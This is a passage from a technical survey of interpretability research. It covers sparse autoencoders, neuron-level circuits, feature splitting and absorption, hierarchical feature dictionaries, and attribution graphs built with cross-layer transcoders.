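Real SAEs behave much like this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find "canonical units", a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

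If adding a feature from the larger SAE improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and the added feature duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions instead. They classed a feature in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity to the closest decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

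By this measure, 657 of the features in the 1,536-entry SAE had no counterpart in the 768-entry one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and that SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59 on text where the "make sure" feature was active, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. The larger SAEs did not reach a natural stopping point either, since the error kept falling up to the largest, from 2.72 to 1.14.

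To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a further SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-entry SAE. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of the 2,304 pieces in its dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The pieces resembled the features of SAEs with similarly small dictionaries, which suggests that large SAEs combine features that small SAEs represent separately, as in the red cube example. As a check, a language model read descriptions of a feature's pieces and picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

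The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so these pieces may not capture everything in "Einstein". Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 entries each, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Hu and colleagues noted in 2026 that the subspaces the features occupy are more stable. The same is true of the toy example, because redness, cubeness and "red cube" all lie in one plane, and an SAE could reliably find that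 plane while learning different directions within it from run to run.

These results bear on a debate that Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind started in 2024 with the essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent some features as directions, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature is good evidence for it. The strong hypothesis is that a network consists of such features, so a complete list of them would explain everything it does. An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how such a list could fall short. A chess program tends to bring its queen out early, although no line of its code contains that rule. The tendency is real and comes from the program's workings, but nobody could find it by listing what the program represents.

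The strong hypothesis could still be true of features that SAEs fail to find. But SAEs have not produced one consistent list of features, which removes the main practical reason to believe it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith's own team announced that by December 2025 it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards methods that solve specific safety problems.

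### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons don't depend on a dictionary size or a random seed, so two researchers who study the same network will find the same ones. The long-standing objection to them is that they are polysemantic. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum essay, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives similar evidence for the image classifier AlexNet, where the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most) captured what the network does better than neurons did and were easier for people to understand.

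Many researchers therefore expected a circuit built from neurons to be hopelessly large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average activation and computed

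$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, in which they ablated the circuit and kept the rest. There a perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task.

The circuits came close to perfect on both tests with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. They are about as small as circuits built from SAE features of the same model.

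Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices. One was that previous researchers had treated the values an MLP layer writes to the residual stream as neurons, though these aren't natural units, since one could rotate the stream. Using the activations inside the layer instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

The other choice was how to pick the neurons. Ablating each one separately is slow, so researchers estimate its effect from gradients. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which scores a neuron as

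$$\Delta v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the original sentence and one with the subject's number changed. RelP takes the gradient from a copy of the network with its nonlinear steps frozen at their current values, which makes the estimate less noisy. The final tests used the original network.

This removes an important reason to prefer learned features on grounds of simplicity. If both kinds of circuit have about the same number of parts, the neuron circuit gives the shorter explanation, because it needs no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error to explain. But choosing between two verb forms is a narrow behaviour, and a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand.

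The second experiment was about readability. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had found learned features for these steps in one of Anthropic's models. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of a Llama model. Their method returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the earlier study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

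They then steered each group. Steering five of the six changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. These results are strong evidence about those neurons but weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the researchers selected the 23 neurons, which make up less than a tenth of the total, for being easy to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

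### "Already clean"

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, makes a much broader claim in two publications. It has a commercial interest in networks being easy to interpret, so independent tests of its results matter more than usual.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) is an informal essay that offers a "working hypothesis". Cammarata, who co-wrote "Zoom In", now thinks that paper's interpretation of the car feature spread over dog neurons was wrong. If the network were storing the car there, later layers would have to recover it from the combination of those neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

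On this account, neurons in the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools for looking at neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Neurons in smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things either.

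In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole". Cammarata's rough estimates are that 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

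The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. Cammarata describes much of what looks like polysemanticity as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how the neuron came to respond to all three, but they may still have different effects on later layers, and a critic could reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two jobs with a shared history.

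In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deal with this by classifying neurons according to their role in circuits, meaning which earlier neurons drive them and how later ones use their output. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

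When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' contribution to performance comes from a few strong activations. When they grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved, most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, which a second model could use to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating them. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

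The 73% figure is the most informative because it measures whether a description captures what the neuron contributes to the rest of the network. Telling relevant text from random text is much easier, since almost any rough description of the topic would do. Given the 2013 finding about random combinations, it also matters how much better neurons do than arbitrary directions. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines but don't state any of the headline figures relative to them. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

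Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but its output is the same in both cases.

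They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. So a neuron can have a clear role without being the unit that explains a fact. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

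### How many neurons, and on what text

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every family of dense models, meaning those without experts:

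| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The increase makes a full account of each prediction longer, but it doesn't show that a larger model's neurons are any less clean, because a larger model can also do more. In the circuits of Arora and colleagues, 200 neurons were enough for one behaviour when everything else was held at its average.

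Two further objections concern the mixture-of-experts design. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When that expert is included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8% they report for the experts the router chooses. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method and found the neurons almost as selective. Nobody has run that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

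Neither objection tests Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that is rarely active can still have several jobs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different worry, that the results may depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so the descriptions should also hold for nonsense text, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. They should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Neurons that have one job on ordinary web text might have others on unusual inputs.

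The best unit may also lie between the single neuron and the whole circuit. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for small, recurring groups of neurons that doesn't specify their function in advance. In one case, the researchers removed all the MLP neurons in six layers except for six neurons plus four that are always active, and the prediction barely changed. For many prompts, however, the search found no such group.

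### Networks trained to be clean

Some theoretical work suggests that neurons make good units in some networks but not in others. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) models data as generated by many hidden variables, only a few of which are active at once. The best code assigns individual neurons to individual variables if there are enough neurons and their activations can't be negative. If there are too few, the best code spreads each variable over several neurons, and a method like an SAE can recover the variables.

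This would help to explain why neurons in small models can look so mixed. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method splits each into 24 more specific subunits. The second neuron had scored 0.93 on an automated test of interpretability, so a high score doesn't rule out a mixture. These examples fit poorly with Cammarata's view that a smaller network just has coarser concepts, since it is hard to name a concept that covers both web styling and conversation.

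If the units depend on how a network is built, developers could build networks with cleaner units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Then they pruned the networks on simple hand-made tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were small enough to trace connection by connection, and many of their neurons matched natural concepts, such as whether a quotation mark is single or double.

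For a network of a given size, forcing more weights to zero made the circuits easier to understand but the model worse at predicting text. This trade-off improved in larger networks, though Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than widely used language models have.

Limiting the activations instead of the weights may involve a smaller trade-off. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network that keeps only its strongest neuron activations. In the test, a language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether each of 20 passages would activate it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.866, which is 43% higher than for an ordinary network with the same loss, implying about 0.61 for the ordinary network. Such networks show that training can produce interpretable neurons,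 but they don't explain the dense models already in use. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on linking a sparse network to an existing dense one, so that researchers could use the sparse network's circuits to explain the dense network's behaviour.

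## Features that contain other features

SAEs of different sizes find different features in the same network. A broad feature in a small dictionary tends to split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This suggests that features form hierarchies, with "punctuation" above "comma" and "animal" above "bird". Such a hierarchy is not necessarily an order of explanation, since the network may not identify something as an animal before it identifies which animal it is.

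*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if the first is active whenever the second is. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a comma feature is a child of a punctuation feature. The definition only concerns which features occur together, so it doesn't imply that the network uses one to compute the other.

### Splitting and absorption

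Splitting happens when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found an example in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, which had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase L and another for tokens that start with an uppercase L. To detect such cases, they trained a classifier to recognise a first letter from one SAE feature, then from two. If the second feature improves the classifier markedly, the SAE has probably split the letter between them. They don't consider splitting much of a problem, since both features are easy to find. Some researchers who decompose a network's weights instead of its activations claim to avoid it altogether.

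Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, feature 6510 seems to respond to tokens that start with S. It activates on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Feature 1085 activates on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as feature 6510's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds about the same amount of that direction to the residual stream.

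To check whether this component matters, the researchers ablated features on the token "short" while the model was naming its first letter. Ablating feature 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction beforehand, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, which shows that for this word the specific feature was providing the first-letter information in place of the general feature.

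The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let $s$ and $h$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $s$ stands for "starts with S" and $h$ for everything else about the word "short", so the word's activation is $s + h$. As with the red cube, one entry for the combination has a lower penalty than two separate entries. The combined entry can replace the one for $h$ because "short" always starts with S, whereas the red cube needed an extra entry because some cubes aren't red.

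Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's entry stopped responding whenever the child was present, and the child's entry pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

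### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to remove this incentive. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller SAEs, like a Russian doll. In their experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 entries had to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a term that helps to keep entries from going dead, the loss is the sum of the errors at each size:

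$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ entries. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" comes later. If the "starts with S" entry is active on "short", the smallest reconstruction is $s$ and its error is $\lVert h \rVert^2 = 1$. If the entry stays silent, the error is $\lVert s + h \rVert^2 = 2$. Absorption now has a cost, even though the full dictionary could still reconstruct the word perfectly.

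With an average of 40 active entries per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. The absorption rate is the share of tokens for which a classifier finds the first letter in the activations but the SAE's letter features are inactive and a more specific feature represents the letter instead. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one entry per letter, compared with three for the standard SAE, but it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

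In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 entries had a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a standard SAE with 1,000 entries, this feature no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 entries had both a general feature that still responded to the two names and separate features for them. The model was the same each time, so the missing responses came from how the researchers trained the SAE.

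### Finding parents by coverage

Given a trained SAE, researchers need a way to decide which features are parents of which. The usual test is activation coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active:

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ are both active}}{\text{number of tokens on which } c \text{ is active}}$$

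Suppose a comma feature is active on 200 tokens, and a punctuation feature is active on 190 of those and on 1,810 others. The punctuation feature covers $190/200 = 0.95$ of the comma feature's tokens, so with a threshold of 0.9 it counts as a parent of the comma feature. The comma feature covers only $190/2000 = 0.095$ of the punctuation feature's tokens, so it doesn't count as a parent of the punctuation feature.

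Absorption can make this test miss real pairs. If feature 6510 is inactive on every instance of "short", its coverage of feature 1085 is zero. The test also accepts false pairs. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in an SAE for GPT-2 that was active on 20% of tokens and had no readable meaning. Its direction was close to the one along which the activations vary most. It had perfect coverage of most of the less active features with a readable meaning, so the test counted it as their parent. Frequency alone doesn't explain the perfect scores, because a feature active on a random fifth of tokens would cover only about a fifth of another feature's activations.

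The problem also affects features that are active less often. One such feature responded mainly to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". By the coverage test, its children included a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on those words too and the test counts any activation above zero. Both examples come from Cao and colleagues' Tree SAEs, in which a child can be active only when its assigned parent is. But they found a similar mismatch in a Matryoshka SAE, where the coverage was about 0.98.

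### The reconstruction condition and Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that the parent's direction must help to reconstruct the child's concept. They score a pair by

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and $d_c^{*}$ is the direction of the child's concept in the network's activations. If the child's similarity to $d_c^{*}$ is 0.7 and the parent's is 0.4, the score is 0.4. If the parent's similarity is 0.02, the score is 0.02, however good the child is. The time feature scored much lower with the political child than with two children that were about time.

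$d_c^{*}$ is estimated by training a linear classifier to distinguish tokens on which the child feature is active from all others. The result is called the true concept direction, but the classifier's labels come from the child feature's own activations, so it learns any mistakes in them.

Neither condition is enough alone. A feature for the prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the concept direction for "Monday" than the time feature was, so by the reconstruction score alone it would have been the better parent for the Monday feature. Coverage is meant to ensure that a parent is general enough for all of the child's uses, and reconstruction is meant to ensure that the two have related meanings.

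A Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. Its features are arranged in layers, and each is attached to a parent in an earlier layer or to the root. The SAE sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active, which guarantees full coverage. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss requires the first layer alone to reconstruct the activations, then the first two layers together, and so on. If a time feature were active on "Republican", it would add an irrelevant direction to the early reconstruction and increase the error. Training also moves dead children to parents whose tokens still have large errors.

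The main test used GPT-2 and SAEs with about 24,000 features each. The researchers sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted a parent-child pair as hierarchical if both decoder directions were among the five closest to the child's concept direction. A substantially larger share of pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs, including when the researchers ignored the tree and searched for pairs by coverage. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs at avoiding absorption and splitting, and reconstructed the activations better, but they were slightly worse at keeping independent concepts apart and had more dead features. Some pairs in the tree also failed the reconstruction condition.

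These results are good evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence about GPT-2, because Cao and colleagues designed the SAE to satisfy the conditions they then tested. The same applies to the SAE in *Digging Deeper* (2026). Each of its top-level features has its own small dictionary, whose entries contribute only when that feature is active, so it would find child features with parents in any network.

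### When a parent replaces its children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when it is cheaper for an SAE to represent a whole family of concepts by one shared direction. Take a parent such as "fruit", with a direction $v$ of length 1. Each child, such as "apple" or "pear", has the direction

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

where $r_i$ is a direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to $v$ and to the other $r$'s, and $\alpha$ measures how far each child differs from the parent. If $k$ children are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions. The SAE pays the squared reconstruction error plus a price $\lambda$ for each active entry.

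With one entry per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is $\lambda k$. With only the parent entry, the SAE pays $\lambda$ once but loses the $k$ differences, each of which adds $\alpha^2$ to the error, so the cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The two costs are equal at the boundary

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

and the parent is cheaper above it. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the result depends on how many children are active:

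| Active children ($k$) | Boundary | Cost with child entries | Cost with parent entry | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Children |
| 5 | 0.625 | 4.0 | 3.3 | Parent |

With one active child there is no boundary, because the child entry always has the smaller penalty. The "short" example has only one active child, so the formula doesn't explain the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for nearly the opposite process, in which the general direction replaces the specific ones.

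On artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this check compared the losses of the two strategies directly, so it mostly confirmed the algebra. When the researchers trained SAEs on similar data, the switch occurred where they predicted in 12 of 16 settings.

To test a real model, they used public SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They decided in advance to measure how often one SAE feature was the most active for all the children in a family, and to require a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this measure and the predicted boundary. The correlation was +0.41, so this first test failed. They traced the problem to family size, since a single feature is more likely to be the most active across a small family by chance.

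They then developed a new measure on 50 families and fixed it before testing it on others. It takes the similarity between the SAE's decoder directions and the parent's direction in the activations, and subtracts the average similarity for the children. A lower boundary should favour the parent, so the theory predicts a negative correlation. After controlling for family size, they found:

| Layer | Families used to develop the measure | New families |
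|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

As a comparison, the children in each family were replaced with children from other families 500 times. Both results on new families fell outside the range this produced ($p = 0.002$, the lowest value possible with 500 draws), so the correlations are unlikely to come from arbitrary groupings of words. But the parent's direction was estimated differently at the two layers, and the method used at layer 6 didn't pass the same comparison at layer 11 ($p = 0.108$).

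The correlations also test only part of the formula. Zhang and colleagues couldn't count how many children were active at once, so they used family size in place of $k$. Once they controlled for family size, nearly all the remaining variation in the boundary came from $\alpha^2$. The results support the prediction that families whose members differ less have more parent-like dictionaries, but they provide little evidence about the effect of $k$.

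### The geometry of hierarchical concepts

Evidence for hierarchy also comes from work that doesn't use SAEs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) estimates vectors for 957 WordNet concepts from the unembedding vectors of the language model Gemma, which convert the final residual stream into a logit for each token. The paper's theory predicts that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or its equivalent in more dimensions), and that a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement.

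For example, let animal be $(1, 0, 0)$, bird $(1, 1, 0)$ and fish $(1, 0, 1)$. Moving from fish to bird adds $(0, 1, -1)$, which leaves the first coordinate alone, so the model should change which animal it talks about without becoming more or less likely to talk about animals. One can test this by computing

$$\cos(\text{child} - \text{parent},\; \text{parent})$$

which should be near zero for real pairs. It isn't near zero for just any pair. If the supposed parent is perpendicular to the child and equally long, the value is about −0.71. A value near zero means that the child's vector includes the parent's.

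Park and colleagues found the predicted geometry in Gemma. The forum essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the significance of this finding, arguing that the same orthogonality and shapes occur practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a different explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. The closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they tend to appear near each other in text. For a small tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart modelled the strength of this tendency as $1.967\,e^{-1.235 d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two words in the tree. This gives about 0.57 for bird and animal (one step), 0.17 for bird and fish (two steps), and 0.01 for bird and tree (four steps).

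They proved that if co-occurrence falls with distance like this, the main directions of variation in the word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In the organism example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word vectors from word2vec, an older method based on co-occurrence, and in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

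Like Gemma's vectors, vectors built only from the co-occurrence formula scored close to zero on the parent–child test, while randomly assigned parents gave values well away from zero. So the test distinguishes real parents from random ones, but a network can pass it without a mechanism for hierarchy. The theory covers word2vec-style vectors but not the training of transformers. A model might also still use the geometry once it exists.

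### Does the parent explain the child?

A network can compute specific features before the general feature that contains them. In the dog-head circuit from "Zoom In", the network first detects left-facing and right-facing heads, then combines them into a feature for heads facing either way. The general feature is the parent by coverage, because it is active whenever either of the specific ones is. But the specific features are upstream, and they explain the general one. Similarly, it is natural to say that a word starts with S because it is "short", but odd to say the reverse.

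Features from a single SAE usually describe the activations at one layer, so neither parent nor child is upstream of the other. The Tree SAE imposes the rule that a child can be active only when its parent is, and the results don't show that GPT-2 has a matching step. The hierarchy may still be useful as a concise description, since "punctuation, specifically a comma" relates the comma feature to dozens of others.

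Evidence for a stronger kind of priority would have to come from interventions. Zhang and colleagues added a family's parent direction to Pythia's residual stream, which raised the logit for the parent category relative to others by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. The parent and child directions therefore affect the output, but the experiment can't separate the parent's role from the child's because each child direction contains the parent direction.

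Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested interventions on whole hierarchies in four models. For each category, such as "part of Japan", they estimated a direction in the intermediate layers. They could often read an item's category from these directions even when changing the directions had little effect. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms identified the right category 80% of the time, but editing them changed the model's preferred category as intended only 12% of the time. A hierarchy that researchers can decode may therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

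The most relevant experiment changed only the country in the representation of a place and then tested the model's answers about the place's country, region and continent. If France replaced Japan in the representation of Tokyo, for instance, the region should become Western Europe and the continent Europe. In such cases, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the new country above the old one 30% of the time, the new region above the old one 56% of the time and the new continent above the old one 63% of the time. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, such as China for Japan, the region and continent answers stayed correct in 85% of cases.

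If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent shouldn't change more often than the country. A more likely explanation is that the direction for France includes a component for Europe, since the researchers estimated it from places that are in both. To show that the general category has priority, one would need to show that changing the continent changes the country, but changing the country doesn't change the continent. That test isn't possible with directions like these, because any edit that replaces Japan with France also replaces Asia with Europe.

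## How features and circuits define each other

Features in the same layer can't cause one another, so a hierarchy of them doesn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. To explain this, researchers link features across layers into circuits. They then use the circuits to work out what the features do, so the explanation may be circular.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed the forerunner of today's method in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term for the remainder. Because this sum is exact, they could treat the features and errors as parts of the network's own computation. For each feature or error, they estimated how much the output would change if it took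 its value from a different sentence. They kept those with the largest effects and chose the connections between them in a similar way.

Fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues later traced the apparent advantage of SAEs to how researchers had defined and picked the neurons. One circuit of 86 nodes handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help carry the information there. This algorithm is easy to follow, but the 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Most of the model's performance depended on parts that Marks and colleagues had left out to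 keep the circuit readable.

Another drawback of SAE features, as Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out, is that the strength of the link between two of them changes from input to input. Transcoders avoid this, apparently with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs in an image generator, at three layers and in both the text and image streams. In all six cases, transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as, or slightly better than, SAEs with the same number of active features.

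### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the transcoder method to produce attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to one output token.

They began by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature in a CLT reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

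$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero.

The CLT lets features write to later layers because networks often strengthen the same feature several times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, whereas the CLT represented them all in layer 1. In an 18-layer model, the average path from the prompt to the output had a length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

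When a CLT replaced all the MLP layers of this model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore corrected the replacement for each prompt they studied. At every layer and position, they added back the difference between the CLT's estimate and the real MLP output. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each head attends to each position, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected model's activations and outputs then matched the original's exactly on that prompt.

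With these parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

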